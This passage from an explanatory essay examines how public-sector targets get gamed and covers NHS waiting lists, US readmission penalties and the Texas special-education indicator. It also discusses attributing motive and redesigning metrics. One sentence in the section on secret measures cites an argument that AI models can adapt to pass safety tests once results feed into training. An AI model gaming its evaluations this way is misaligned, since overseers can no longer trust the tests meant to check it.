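Patient surveys offer a rough check on how much of the reported improvement was real. Hospitals reported that the share of patients dealt with within four hours rose from 77 percent in 2002 to 96 percent in 2004–05. In surveys that asked patients about their own visits, the share rose from 69 to 77 percent over about the same period. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but the surveys suggest that the real improvement was less than half as large as the official one.

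The worst harm in Bevan and Hood's account occurred at a large hospital that met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and probably more.

Bevan and Hood could not estimate how common gaming was, because nobody systematically audited the data. In the studies they cite, between 7 and 33 percent of organisations had done it. Their evidence is consistent with the Scotland comparison, because the average patient could have got treatment sooner while some patients suffered badly, and 25 cases of blindness would not appear in national death rates. Bevan later argued in the BMJ that the targets had brought real improvements in care (*Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, Bevan, 2009).

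### American penalties for readmissions

Researchers disagree about both the benefits and the harms of the target set by the US Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program. Congress created the programme in 2010 for Medicare, the federal insurance that covers older Americans. Since October 2012, a hospital has lost money if more of its patients than expected, given their health, are readmitted within 30 days of discharge. The target first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. The maximum penalty was originally 1 percent of all the hospital's Medicare payments and is now 3 percent.

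The goal was better care during and after a hospital stay, but a hospital could also lower its readmission rate by refusing to readmit patients who needed to come back.

Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, looked for evidence of this in 8.3 million hospital stays over four periods from 2005 to 2015. The share of heart failure patients who died within 30 days of discharge rose by 0.27 percentage points between the two periods before the programme, by 0.49 points after the announcement, and by another 0.52 points after the penalties began. Deaths after pneumonia also began to rise faster, but deaths after heart attacks did not.

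The first acceleration for heart failure, 0.22 percentage points, would amount to nearly 700 extra deaths a year among the roughly 300,000 heart failure patients who left hospital alive. Most of the increase for heart failure and pneumonia was among people who died without being readmitted, as we would expect if hospitals were turning patients away.

However, Wadhera and colleagues found no significant increase in deaths within 45 days of *admission* after the penalties began. If a hospital sends dying patients home sooner, fewer die in hospital and more die in the weeks after discharge, but the total stays the same. This may account for part of the rise, so they did not conclude that the programme had caused it.

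Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues used similar Medicare data in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After Hospitalization* (2018) and found no evidence that the programme increased deaths. Deaths after discharge for heart failure had been rising since 2007, three years before the announcement. Between 2006 and 2014, deaths in hospital fell from 4.3 to 3.5 percent, while deaths in the month after discharge rose from 7.4 to 9.2 percent. The combined rate still rose, but patients were also getting sicker.

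The two results for heart failure are closer than the papers' conclusions suggest. Khera and colleagues tested whether the monthly trend became steeper. Over a 30-month period, their estimate implies an average of about 0.09 points of extra deaths, with a margin of error from −0.03 to 0.22. Wadhera and colleagues' estimate of 0.22 is at the top of that range. The results for pneumonia differ more, because the same calculation gives a range from −0.18 to 0.03, well below Wadhera and colleagues' estimate of 0.22.

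Economists have also disputed whether the penalties reduced readmissions. In *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, Gupta (2021) compared hospitals that faced different risks of a penalty and found that the penalties accounted for two-thirds of the fall in readmissions and also reduced deaths from heart attacks. Gupta attributes about half of the effect to better care. In an earlier draft, Gupta identified the other mechanism as a change in which patients hospitals admitted, so some of the improvement may have come from the behaviour that critics feared.

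Ziedan and Kaestner (2021), in *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?*, found that the program had little effect. They argue that hospitals have no proven way to prevent readmissions and can't easily tell which ones are preventable. *The Effect of Performance Pay Incentives on Market Frictions*, by Gupta, David and Kim, provides some support for this. A home health care firm gave more care to heart disease patients from hospitals at greater risk of a penalty, but the extra care did not appear to reduce readmissions.

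### Why the studies disagree

The American programme covered most of the country at once, so researchers had no comparison region like Scotland. Each team had to estimate what would have happened without the programme, and each used a different method.

| Study | Basis for the estimate | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wadhera and colleagues | The change between two earlier periods | That change may have been unusually small |
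| Khera and colleagues | A straight line through the 51 months before the announcement | The real trend may have been curved |
| Gupta | Hospitals with fewer readmissions in 2006–07 | Hospitals with more readmissions may have been improving anyway |
| Ziedan and Kaestner | Hospitals just below the level that triggers a penalty | Those hospitals may have responded to the threat too |

Ziedan and Kaestner tested the assumption behind Gupta's method. They found that for heart attacks and heart failure, a high readmission rate in 2006–07 already predicted a fall in readmissions up to three years before the penalties. Some hospitals with high rates may have had a bad year and then moved back toward the average, as in the regressional mechanism described earlier.

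Their own method uses the fact that a hospital pays nothing until its readmissions exceed the expected number, after which the penalty grows with the excess. If larger penalties cause larger improvements, a graph of later readmissions should bend where the penalty begins. They found no clear bend, only weak evidence of one for heart failure in 2014.

This is good evidence that hospitals did not respond much to a slightly larger penalty, but weaker evidence that the programme did nothing, because a hospital just below the threshold also has a reason to improve. Ziedan and Kaestner looked for bends elsewhere and found no convincing ones, but no bend would appear if all hospitals responded similarly. Their main analysis also covers only about a third of the penalised hospitals.

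Changes in record-keeping can also make a target's benefit look larger than it is. Ziedan and Kaestner cite a study that attributed much of the fall in risk-adjusted readmissions after 2011 to a change in electronic coding. Hospitals began to record more of each patient's other illnesses, which made patients look sicker and so lowered the risk-adjusted rate for the same number of readmissions.

Average results can also hide who gains. In *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older*, the death rate after heart attacks was 1.5 percentage points below the projected rate for Black patients and close to it for white patients. The true difference for Black patients could be anywhere from almost nothing to 3 points.

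An analyst assessing this programme should therefore enter ranges in the table instead of single figures. The programme could account for almost none of the fall in readmissions or as much as two-thirds of it. Its effect on deaths could range from several hundred more a year to a modest reduction. Since a death matters far more than a readmission, even a small chance that the programme caused extra deaths could decide the overall assessment.

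### The case for targets and the case against

Targets direct effort. Without them, managers may have to pursue several conflicting goals, some of them unstated, and fail whatever they do. Bevan and Hood describe this as one alternative to targets, and the others they consider also have problems.

Published targets also expose failure. Long waits had been a problem in the NHS for 40 years, and The King's Fund, a health think tank, notes that the strict target regime is credited with cutting them faster in England than elsewhere in the UK. Propper and colleagues suggest that staff may have adopted the target as a shared mission because most people agreed that waits were too long. They also suggest that it helped that the government provided more money and announced the limits years ahead, which gave hospitals time to reorganise.

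The main objection is that targets displace judgement. Under the ambulance rules, some patients in urgent need got lower priority than less serious cases in the top category. A hospital could earn the highest rating even if one of its clinical services was scandalously poor, and one study found no relationship between hospitals' ratings and the quality of their adult critical care. In the BMJ debate with Bevan, James Gubb argued that focusing on targets meant ignoring underlying problems important to patient care.

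Some of this damage builds up slowly. Bevan and Hood warn that honest managers may see others prosper by gaming and start to copy them. A table covering one year would miss this harm, so an analyst should list it separately, even if there is no number for it.

The balance can also change as a target tightens. When the English waiting-time limit was 18 months, very few patients were close to it. By the time it reached six months, the average hospital had to treat over 20 percent of its list within three months to avoid a breach, and the tenth of hospitals under the most pressure had to treat at least 40 percent. Each further cut helped patients less, because the longest waits had already gone, and gave managers more reason to manipulate the list. A target that was worth having at 18 months therefore needs to be reassessed at six months.

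## Describing a harmful outcome without accusing the proposer

An analyst who concludes that a target may do serious harm has to tell the people who proposed it. They may take the finding as an accusation that they wanted the harm, and their opponents may use it as one. A Texas target for special education is a useful test case because the harm is well documented and the motive is still disputed.

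### The Texas indicator

In 2004 the Texas Education Agency began scoring school districts on the share of their pupils in special education, the extra teaching and support that federal law guarantees to children with disabilities who need it. Districts with a share of 8.5 percent or less got the best score. Districts above that level scored worse and could face closer monitoring. Nearly 12 percent of Texas pupils were in special education at the time, so a typical district would have had to cut its share by more than a quarter to get the best score.

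By 2016 the statewide share was about 8.5 percent, the lowest in the country. That September the Houston Chronicle reporter Brian Rosenthal drew national attention to the indicator. The newspaper calculated that about 250,000 more children would have been receiving services if Texas had matched the national rate of 13 percent. The indicator can't explain the whole gap, because Texas was already below the national rate in 2004. If the state had kept its 2004 share, about 170,000 more children would have been in special education. Even that may overstate the effect, since the national share also fell slightly over the period.

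The agency denied that it had set a cap or was trying to save money. It told the US Department of Education that it had worried that districts were placing children in special education unnecessarily, and that it used the indicator to decide which districts to examine more closely.

That concern had some basis. The same monitoring system separately measured whether Black pupils were over-represented in special education. The economists Briana Ballis and Katelyn Heath later found that pressure to reduce this over-representation slightly improved Black pupils' chances of finishing high school and going to college, so schools had probably been placing some of them in special education wrongly.

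In January 2018, federal investigators who had visited 12 districts reported that some had acted specifically to bring their share down. Staff had delayed evaluating children while trying extra help in ordinary classrooms, or had given them dyslexia support without checking whether they qualified for special education. The investigators concluded that the agency had broken federal law by failing to ensure that districts identified and evaluated every child who might need services, and that the indicator had contributed to this. Between 2003–04 and 2016–17, the number of children in special education fell by about 32,000, while total enrolment grew by about a million. Texas had dropped the indicator before the report, and the legislature had banned such targets in 2017.

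Ballis and Heath also estimated the policy's effect on pupils by comparing districts that were far above 8.5 percent when the policy began with districts that were already close to it. They estimated that losing special education because of the policy reduced a pupil's chance of finishing high school by roughly 50 percentage points and of entering college by nearly 40. These estimates apply only to children on the borderline of qualifying, and they may be too high. If the policy also led to worse teaching for pupils who stayed in special education, the method would attribute that damage to the pupils who left.

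### Four claims about a harmful target

People who say that the Texas indicator "denied children help" may be making any of four claims, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed | The Texas indicator |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful solution exists | The formula and the rules | A district can lower its share by delaying or refusing evaluations |
| Responders are likely to choose it | Incentives, costs and data on behaviour | The best score required a large cut, and the statewide share fell to about 8.5 percent |
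| The proposer foresaw it | Warnings, drafts or minutes from before the decision | The federal findings do not settle this |
| The proposer wanted it | Evidence that the harm was a reason for choosing the policy | The agency denies it, and the federal findings do not settle this either |

As with coercion in the fertility table, a list of ways to meet a target supports only the claim that a harmful way exists. An analyst would produce the same list for the 8.5 percent indicator whether a finance official looking for savings or a charity worried about misdiagnosis had proposed the indicator.

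Incentives and data can show that responders are likely to choose the harmful solution, but they are poor evidence of the proposer's state of mind. An outcome may look obvious only after it has happened, and an official who could have foreseen it may not have done so. The Texas agency saw the share of children in special education fall year after year, but an official who believed that districts were placing too many children there would have taken this as a sign that the policy was working. To show that the official knew the policy was doing harm, an investigator would need other evidence, such as a complaint from parents that reached the official.

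Foreseeing a harmful outcome is also weak evidence of wanting it. The MPs who complained of "massaged" waiting lists in England had good evidence that hospitals were removing many cases without reporting them as completed, but the word "massaged" implied that somebody had set out to deceive the public.

### Unintended and unforeseen effects

In a 1936 article, the sociologist Robert Merton gave five reasons why people who act with a clear purpose get results they did not expect:

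- *Ignorance*. People seldom know enough to predict every effect, and finding out takes time and money they may need for something else. An education agency can't know exactly how many children in each district need special education.
- *Error*. People misjudge a situation, often by assuming that whatever worked before will work again. Officials who have seen published scores improve exam results may expect them to work as well for special education.
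- *Immediate interest*. Someone wants the intended result so much that they don't consider any others.
- *Basic values*. People do what their values require without asking what will follow. Merton's example, from Max Weber, was of Protestants who worked hard and lived simply out of religious duty. They grew rich, and their wealth undermined the simple living.
- *Self-defeating prediction*. A public forecast changes what people do. Marx predicted that workers would become steadily poorer, which encouraged them to form unions, and the unions helped to prevent it.

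A proposer can make any of these mistakes without malice, but some deserve more blame than others. A proposer who was too eager for results to look for harm can truthfully say that they did not foresee it, and still deserve criticism for not looking. The last reason also applies to analysts. If a proposer reads a warning and fixes the target, the harm never appears, and the analyst may seem to have been wrong.

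Merton wrote of *unanticipated* consequences. He later also called them *unintended*, and most social scientists now use that word for both meanings. But an effect can be unintended and still foreseen. A doctor who prescribes a drug expects some patients to have side effects, doesn't want them to, and judges that the benefit outweighs the harm.

Governments sometimes adopt a policy knowing that it could cause harm. China's one-child policy led many couples who wanted a son to abort female foetuses, and by 2010 there were 118 boys born for every 100 girls. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh found in her 2008 book *Just One Child* that officials had known some rural couples might abandon or kill infant daughters. They told local cadres to teach that girls were as valuable as boys, went ahead with the policy, and barred scholars from studying the problem. Writers often call the shortage of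 girls an unintended consequence, which makes it sound like a surprise.

Politicians can benefit when people assume that a harmful outcome was unforeseen. Many Americans believed that their presidents had stumbled into the Vietnam War in small steps, each expecting the next one to bring success. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the war at the Pentagon, argued in 1972 that advisers had told the presidents in detail how badly it might go. He thought this "quagmire" account suited the presidents because it hid what they had known.

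"Unintended consequence" can mean that officials did not foresee an effect, or that they expected it and accepted it. Where the difference matters, an analyst should avoid the phrase and say which of the two the evidence supports. If there is no evidence for either, the analyst can describe the effect without calling it unintended.

### Why readers hear an accusation anyway

Careful wording may not be enough, because people tend to infer intention from harm. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In both, a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits. The programme will also harm the environment in one story and help it in the other. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about that effect and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The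 programme goes ahead and harms or helps the environment as predicted.

The chairman's attitude to the environment is the same in both stories. But 82 percent of those who read about the harm said he had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23 percent of those who read about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe repeated the test on 42 people with a story about a lieutenant who orders soldiers to a hilltop, caring only about capturing it. When the order moved the soldiers into enemy fire, 77 percent said he had put them there intentionally, compared with 30 percent who said he had intentionally moved them out of it in the other version. Across the two experiments, ratings averaged 4.8 out of 6 for blame and 1.4 for praise.

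The original study used small groups of passers-by, but its result has held up well. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, lists two attempts to repeat the study, both successful. The best estimate of the effect's size comes from *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026), which used the chairman's story with a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. In that study, 90.5 percent called the harm intentional and 7.5 percent called the help intentional. The gap was even wider among people in managerial jobs, so an analyst can't assume that senior readers will be more careful about inferring intention.

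One study, *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب* (roughly, "Measuring the replicability of the Knobe effect"), tested 416 Iranian students on 16 stories and found none in which they were more likely to call harm intentional than help. Only 26 students read each story, so the study could have missed a modest difference, but probably not one as large as the one in Germany. The effect may vary between countries or depend on the story. A review, *The Knobe Effect*, cites replications in other cultures and among children.

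Philosophers disagree about the cause. Some think the ordinary idea of acting intentionally includes a moral judgement. Others think people say "intentionally" because denying it would sound like excusing the chairman. On either view, a reader who learns that an official knew about a harm is likely to conclude that the official caused it on purpose.

Denying intention doesn't remove the blame either. In the German study, people who said the chairman had *not* harmed the environment intentionally still rated his blame at 3.7 on average, on a scale from 1 to 6. Naming an agency instead of a minister doesn't necessarily help. Michael and Szigeti, in *The Group Knobe Effect*, ran similar experiments about groups and found evidence that people readily hold groups responsible too.

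The chairman had been warned and said he didn't care, which is rarely true of someone proposing a target. These experiments therefore don't show how people judge an official who never knew, or one who knew and tried to limit the damage. But an analyst's report can put a proposer in much the same position as the chairman, because a minister who has read it can no longer honestly say that nobody mentioned the risk. If the minister then goes ahead and the harm occurs, many people will call it deliberate. Proposers therefore have a reason not to want such a report in writing, but also a reason to reply in writing, explaining why they are going ahead and how they will protect the people at risk.

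### How rivals misread each other's motives

Readers who already distrust a proposer are likely to be harsher. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, asked 285 American Democrats and Republicans why one of the parties engaged in political conflict. People asked about their own party rated love of its own side as a stronger motive than hatred of the other (4.47 to 3.63), while people asked about the opposing party rated hatred as the stronger motive (4.56 to 3.53).

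Surveys of 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians found the same pattern in a violent conflict, though Palestinians rated love only slightly above hatred as a motive for their own side's violence. In another sample of 498 Israelis, those who attributed Palestinian violence more to hatred were less willing to negotiate and less hopeful about peace. The correlations were modest and don't show which attitude came first.

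Waytz and colleagues then offered some of another 331 Democrats and Republicans money for judging the opposing party accurately. People who weren't offered money rated the other party's hatred at 5.27 and its love at 3.89. Those who were offered it rated love higher than hatred, at 4.70 and 4.35, and were slightly more optimistic about resolving the conflict. Some may have given kinder answers because they guessed these would earn the money, but the result suggests that people can judge an opponent's motives more carefully than they do at first.

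These studies concern love and hatred between groups, and none of them tested how people judge policy targets. But the same habit would explain why supporters of a waiting-list target assume its designers wanted faster treatment, while opponents assume they wanted better headlines. Analysts take sides too, so before writing anything about harm, they can write down the proposer's goal, show it to the proposer and ask for corrections. If the proposer doesn't recognise the goal, the analyst may have written down an opponent's version of it.

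### Is a system's purpose what it does?

Some people would reject separating effects from aims. They quote the British management theorist Stafford Beer, who said that the purpose of a system is what it does. On that view, Texas had a system for keeping children out of special education, whatever the agency said about it.

Beer worked in cybernetics, the study of how systems such as machines, animals and organisations regulate themselves. In a 2001 lecture he called the saying a basic dictum that stood for "bald fact". He thought that what a system does was a better starting point for understanding it than good intentions, expectations or moral judgements. He saw no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do something it constantly fails to do. This was advice on how to study a system. A consultant who believes the mission statement will look for why the organisation falls short of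 it, and may never notice what the organisation is set up to produce.

The blogger Scott Alexander criticized the saying in an April 2025 post titled *Come On, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does*. He argued that if it were true, the purpose of a cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients would be to cure two-thirds of them, and the purpose of New York's buses would include emitting carbon dioxide. The hospital is trying to cure everyone and can't, while the bus company accepts the exhaust as a side effect of moving passengers. Alexander's main complaint was that people online use the saying to pick a system's worst result and say that somebody wanted it.

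Defenders replied that he had taken a rule of thumb too literally. They said it was meant for systems that produce the same result for years while the people in charge decline to change them. Some pointed out that Beer was not talking about anyone's private wishes. Others argued that stated purposes deserve little weight, because officials will always describe their policies favorably.

The two sides are partly using "purpose" in different senses. Beer used it to mean the result that a set of rules and rewards reliably produces, which an analyst can study without asking what anyone wanted. Alexander's examples are decisive if the word means somebody's aim, because systems fail and have side effects. The trouble comes when someone proves a purpose in Beer's sense and then blames people as if it had been their aim. Beer wanted to set moral judgement aside at the start, so using his words to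 accuse someone goes against his advice.

The defenders' point about persistence is stronger. A bad result that continues for ten years needs an explanation, and one possibility is that someone benefits from it. But the people in charge may be unaware of it, lack the power to change it, or believe that the alternatives are worse. An analyst can avoid the ambiguity by writing "this target rewards districts for delaying evaluations" and reserving the word "purpose" for goals that someone has stated.

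### Suspicion of the analyst

Proposers may also question the analyst's motives. Hirschman's *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) traces three arguments that opponents of reform had used for two centuries. The *perversity* argument is that a reform will produce the opposite of its aim, the *futility* argument is that it will change nothing, and the *jeopardy* argument is that it will endanger something valuable that people already have. Opponents made such arguments against the French Revolution, votes for working men and the welfare state.

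A report about harmful ways to meet a target is an argument from perversity, so a reformer has some reason to suspect that its author simply dislikes the reform. Hirschman accepted that perverse effects occur but doubted that they were as common as critics claimed, partly because governments make policy in repeated small steps and can notice and correct bad effects along the way. That correction can be slow, however, as the Texas indicator lasted about 12 years. Hirschman also criticised reformers for stock arguments, such as the claim that disaster will follow unless everyone acts immediately.

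An analyst can answer this suspicion by doing things that someone who only wanted to block the policy would avoid. Professing good faith isn't enough, for an analyst or a proposer. The analyst can list the real improvements as carefully as the harms, and apply the same method to the existing policy and to their own preferred alternative. They can also specify a result that would show the warning was wrong. For Texas, this could have been an independent check finding that children whom districts had declined to evaluate were no more likely to need special education than other pupils.

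### Two summaries of the same case

The following summary of the Texas case is typical of an angry press release:

> Texas set out to save money by throwing disabled children out of special education. Officials imposed an 8.5 percent cap, and school districts denied help to 250,000 children, exactly as intended. The agency's talk of over-identification was a cover story.

A fairer version is longer:

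From 2004 the Texas Education Agency gave its best score to districts with no more than 8.5 percent of pupils in special education. Nearly 12 percent of pupils were in special education at the time. The agency said it wanted to identify districts that were placing children there unnecessarily. Districts could also improve their scores by delaying or refusing evaluations, and federal investigators found that some acted specifically to reduce their share. By 2016 the statewide share was about 8.5 percent. Borderline pupils who lost services because of the policy became much less likely to finish high school. The federal findings do not establish whether officials foresaw or wanted this harm.

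| Accusing version | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "set out to save money" | Gives the agency's stated aim and attributes it to the agency | Savings are a possible motive, but the fact that a policy saves money doesn't show why officials chose it |
| "imposed an 8.5 percent cap" | Explains how the scoring worked | The agency disputes the word "cap", and readers can judge the pressure for themselves |
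| "school districts denied help" | Says that some districts acted to reduce their share | Investigators visited 12 districts out of more than a thousand |
| "250,000 children" | Gives the shares before and after | The larger figure is a comparison with the national rate, not a count of children refused help |
| "exactly as the system was designed to do" | Removed | It presents an effect as somebody's aim |
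| "a cover story" | Replaced with a statement of what remains unknown | It accuses officials of lying, and the evidence on Black pupils gives their concern some support |

The fair version still states the harm plainly. It includes the effect on pupils' schooling, which the press release left out, and the comparison with the existing share, which shows the pressure on districts. Softening those facts to spare the agency would mislead readers as badly as the press release does.

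Leaving out who acted is also unfair. "Children were denied services" avoids accusing the agency, but it also hides who denied them, and readers will assume it was whomever they already blame. After the federal report, Governor Greg Abbott criticised a "dereliction of duty" by many school districts as well as the agency's failure to hold them to account. Educators objected that the districts had been responding to the state's own indicator. A report should therefore say what the proposer decided and what the responders did, so that neither is blamed for the other's actions.

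An analyst advising the agency in 2004 would have known much less, but could have written: "A district can reach 8.5 percent by correcting wrong placements or by refusing to evaluate children who need help. Both earn the same score. Because the share that earns the best score is well below the current share, some districts will probably refuse evaluations." This passage states what is possible and makes a forecast that later data could test, without saying anything about what the agency wants.

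### When motive is a proper question

Investigators sometimes need to ask about motive. Colombia's peace tribunal had to because it was deciding who was responsible for murder. It could do so by questioning the officers and examining their orders. Courts also ask about motive when a law burdens one group far more than others.

The US Supreme Court drew a useful distinction in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts ranked veterans who passed a civil service exam above everyone else who passed. Helen Feeney had the second-highest score in one exam but ranked sixth, behind five male veterans, and a veteran with a lower score got the job. More than 98 percent of the state's veterans were men, so the legislators must have known that the law would keep many women out of good jobs.

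The Court upheld the law by seven votes to two, holding that a discriminatory purpose requires more than awareness of the consequences. The legislature must have chosen or reaffirmed the policy at least partly "because of" its harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it. The majority accepted that a practically inevitable harm can support an inference that lawmakers wanted it, but found the law's evident aim of helping veterans outweighed that inference here.

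Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, thought the evidence was strong enough to show purpose. The state had for many years exempted jobs "especially calling for women" from the preference, which left women with mostly low-grade clerical work. It could also have helped veterans in less harmful ways, such as adding points to their exam scores. An investigator should look for both kinds of evidence. If a proposer rejects a design that would serve the stated goal equally well with less harm, that goal does not fully explain the choice.

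*Feeney* sets a demanding standard for one kind of constitutional case, and a policy can be indefensible without meeting that standard. A proposer who accepts a serious harm "in spite of" disliking it may have weighed it badly or ignored people with no power to complain. The analyst can criticise that decision without claiming that anyone wanted the harm.

The Court's word "reaffirmed" matters for targets because officials usually renew them every year. Keeping a target after good evidence of harm arrives is a different decision from adopting it in ignorance. It is then fair to ask the officials what they knew, which alternatives they considered and what benefit they thought justified continuing. They may have a good answer. In the previous section's invented waiting-list example, the target was worth keeping even with 50 wrongful removals, though a minister who kept it should still try to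 find those patients and explain what happened.

The Texas agency gave up the indicator within months of the Chronicle's report, so the question of motive concerns the years before. Settling it would require the agency's internal records showing why officials chose 8.5 percent, whether parents or teachers warned them that districts were refusing evaluations, and what the officials did next.

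## Changing the target and checking how it is met

A proposer warned early can often keep a target's benefits by changing the proxy, the reward or how the figure is checked. Each change prevents some harmful ways of meeting the target but may allow others, so the analyst should recheck the list of solutions after every revision.

*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) reviews most of the available changes to a target. Manheim wants a measure to be cheap, quick, simple, fair and hard to corrupt, and warns that a change that improves one of these qualities often worsens another. Manheim argues from examples and doesn't test the changes against each other, so the evidence for them has to come from elsewhere. An analyst would normally start by measuring something else, because that change disturbs the rest of the policy least.

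### A better proxy

Many American health systems give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complicated illnesses, and use commercial software to choose them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a widely used product that ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care in the coming year. The goal was to find the patients with the greatest need, and cost was the proxy for need.

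The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of one large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward anyone in the top 3 percent of scores. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But care for a Black patient cost about $1,800 a year less than care for a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those above the cut-off. In a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off, the share of Black patients rose to 46.5 percent.

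Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new versions on the same kind of data, changing only what the software predicted.

| What the software predicts | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
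| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The software became better at finding sick patients, though worse at finding expensive ones.

The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758.

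This is strong evidence that a better proxy can help people whom the old one overlooked, but weaker evidence about targets, because nobody in the study was trying to raise a score. If health systems earned money for every high-scoring patient, they could raise scores by relabelling, that is, by recording more diagnoses. A count of diagnosed conditions also leaves out undiagnosed illnesses, which may again be more common among people who get less care.

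### A second measure

If no single proxy is good enough, the proposer can add a second measure that gets worse when responders meet the first harmfully. For example, the NHS could reclaim its £33 payment for closing a case if the same patient is referred again for the same problem within six months.

Suppose 40 percent of wrongly removed patients return, and the hospital repays the £33 it received for each of them. It still keeps an average of £19.80 per wrongful removal. The repayment would have to reach £82.50 to make wrongful removals unprofitable. At that level, if only 5 percent of correctly removed patients return, the hospital keeps an average of about £29 per correct removal, so it still has a reason to delete duplicates.

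The repayment discourages careless removals, but a hospital could avoid it by making it harder for patients to come back. Critics feared that American hospitals facing readmission penalties would do much the same. The hospital would also repay nothing for patients who give up or pay for private treatment.

A second measure also protects work that the first leaves out. As Manheim points out, a school judged half on reading and half on arithmetic isn't judged on science, art or sport, and even a crude measure of those subjects reduces the pressure to drop them. But extra tests take up more teaching time, and they don't help if teachers can cheat on all of them in the same way.

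Officials should be careful about merging several measures into one score. Suppose 80 percent of one school's pupils come from richer families and score 70, while the rest score 50, for an average of 66. In a second school, 40 percent come from richer families and score 72, while the rest score 52. Its average is 60. The second school does better with both groups but ranks lower, and it could most easily raise its average by turning away poorer pupils. Publishing the two groups' results separately removes that incentive.

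### A cap or a weaker reward

Limiting the reward makes extreme methods less profitable. In the earlier rat bounty example, nobody could profit from farming rats if the city bought at most 500 tails per person. Manheim suggests that salespeople who earn a bonus for reaching a fixed number of sales have less reason to steal credit or pester customers than those who must sell as much as possible.

People can get around a cap by splitting a claim among several claimants. A rat farmer, for example, could send four relatives to city hall with 500 tails each. Responders may also treat the cap as the amount to aim for, as the HFC-23 factories did when they produced up to the level eligible for credits and then stopped. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of limits on airline crews' working hours. Airlines that have to measure duty hours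 try to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible. Manheim conjectures that crews may now be more overworked than before the rule, but gives no earlier figures for comparison.

A fixed threshold also gives responders just below it a strong reason to cheat. Suppose a hospital earns £10,000 if it treats 92 percent of patients on time. At 91.9 percent, the last tenth of a point is worth the whole £10,000. If the hospital instead earns £1,000 for each point between 82 and 92 percent, the same tenth is worth £100. The hospital can still earn up to £10,000, but it has much less reason to falsify a few records.

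### Secret and random measures

Responders can't aim at a measure they don't know about. Exam boards rely on this when they write new questions each year, and it works because pupils still know which subject to study. If responders don't know the goal either, a secret measure gives them nothing to work towards.

A secret measure tends not to stay secret. People infer it from who gets rewarded, and officials who are judged on the same results may leak it. Secrecy may be especially short-lived in AI safety testing. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that test results can feed directly into a model's training, so the model adapts without anyone having to work out how to pass the test.

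A proposer can get some of the same protection openly by publishing a list of measures and drawing one at random after the year ends. If the list has five measures, a trick that raises only one of them and would otherwise earn £500 is worth £100 on average. An honest improvement in only one area loses value in the same way, so the draw favours actions that raise several measures at once. Those actions may include better teaching, but they also include excluding weak pupils from every test.

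Choosing measures at random therefore protects better against narrow gaming than against broad cheating. It can also seem unfair, since two schools with equally good results overall may get different rewards. Officials could instead choose the measures after seeing the results, which would let them ignore a figure that responders have obviously manipulated. Manheim warns that this also lets them favour whomever they like, and suggests having an uninvolved third party choose under rules announced in advance.

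### Independent measurement

None of these changes helps much if responders control the figures. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to hire and pay their own environmental auditors. The rules limited how many factories an audit team could inspect, made factories change auditors after three years and allowed the regulator to bar auditors who filed false reports. Even so, factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the required readings would usually cost.

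Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 factories over two years. They kept 240 under the old rules and randomly selected 233 for four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
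- Independent engineers repeated 20 percent of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a factory as within the limit in 29 percent of cases. The new system reduced that rate by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest people.

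About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions themselves and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in factories under the new system. If readings follow a bell curve, that would move a factory from the median to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest factories improved most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for those far over the limit.

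Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Higher pay without repeat readings, for example, would let auditors take the money and keep inventing results. Auditors still arranged their visits in advance, which gave factories a chance to run their filters on the day of the visit.

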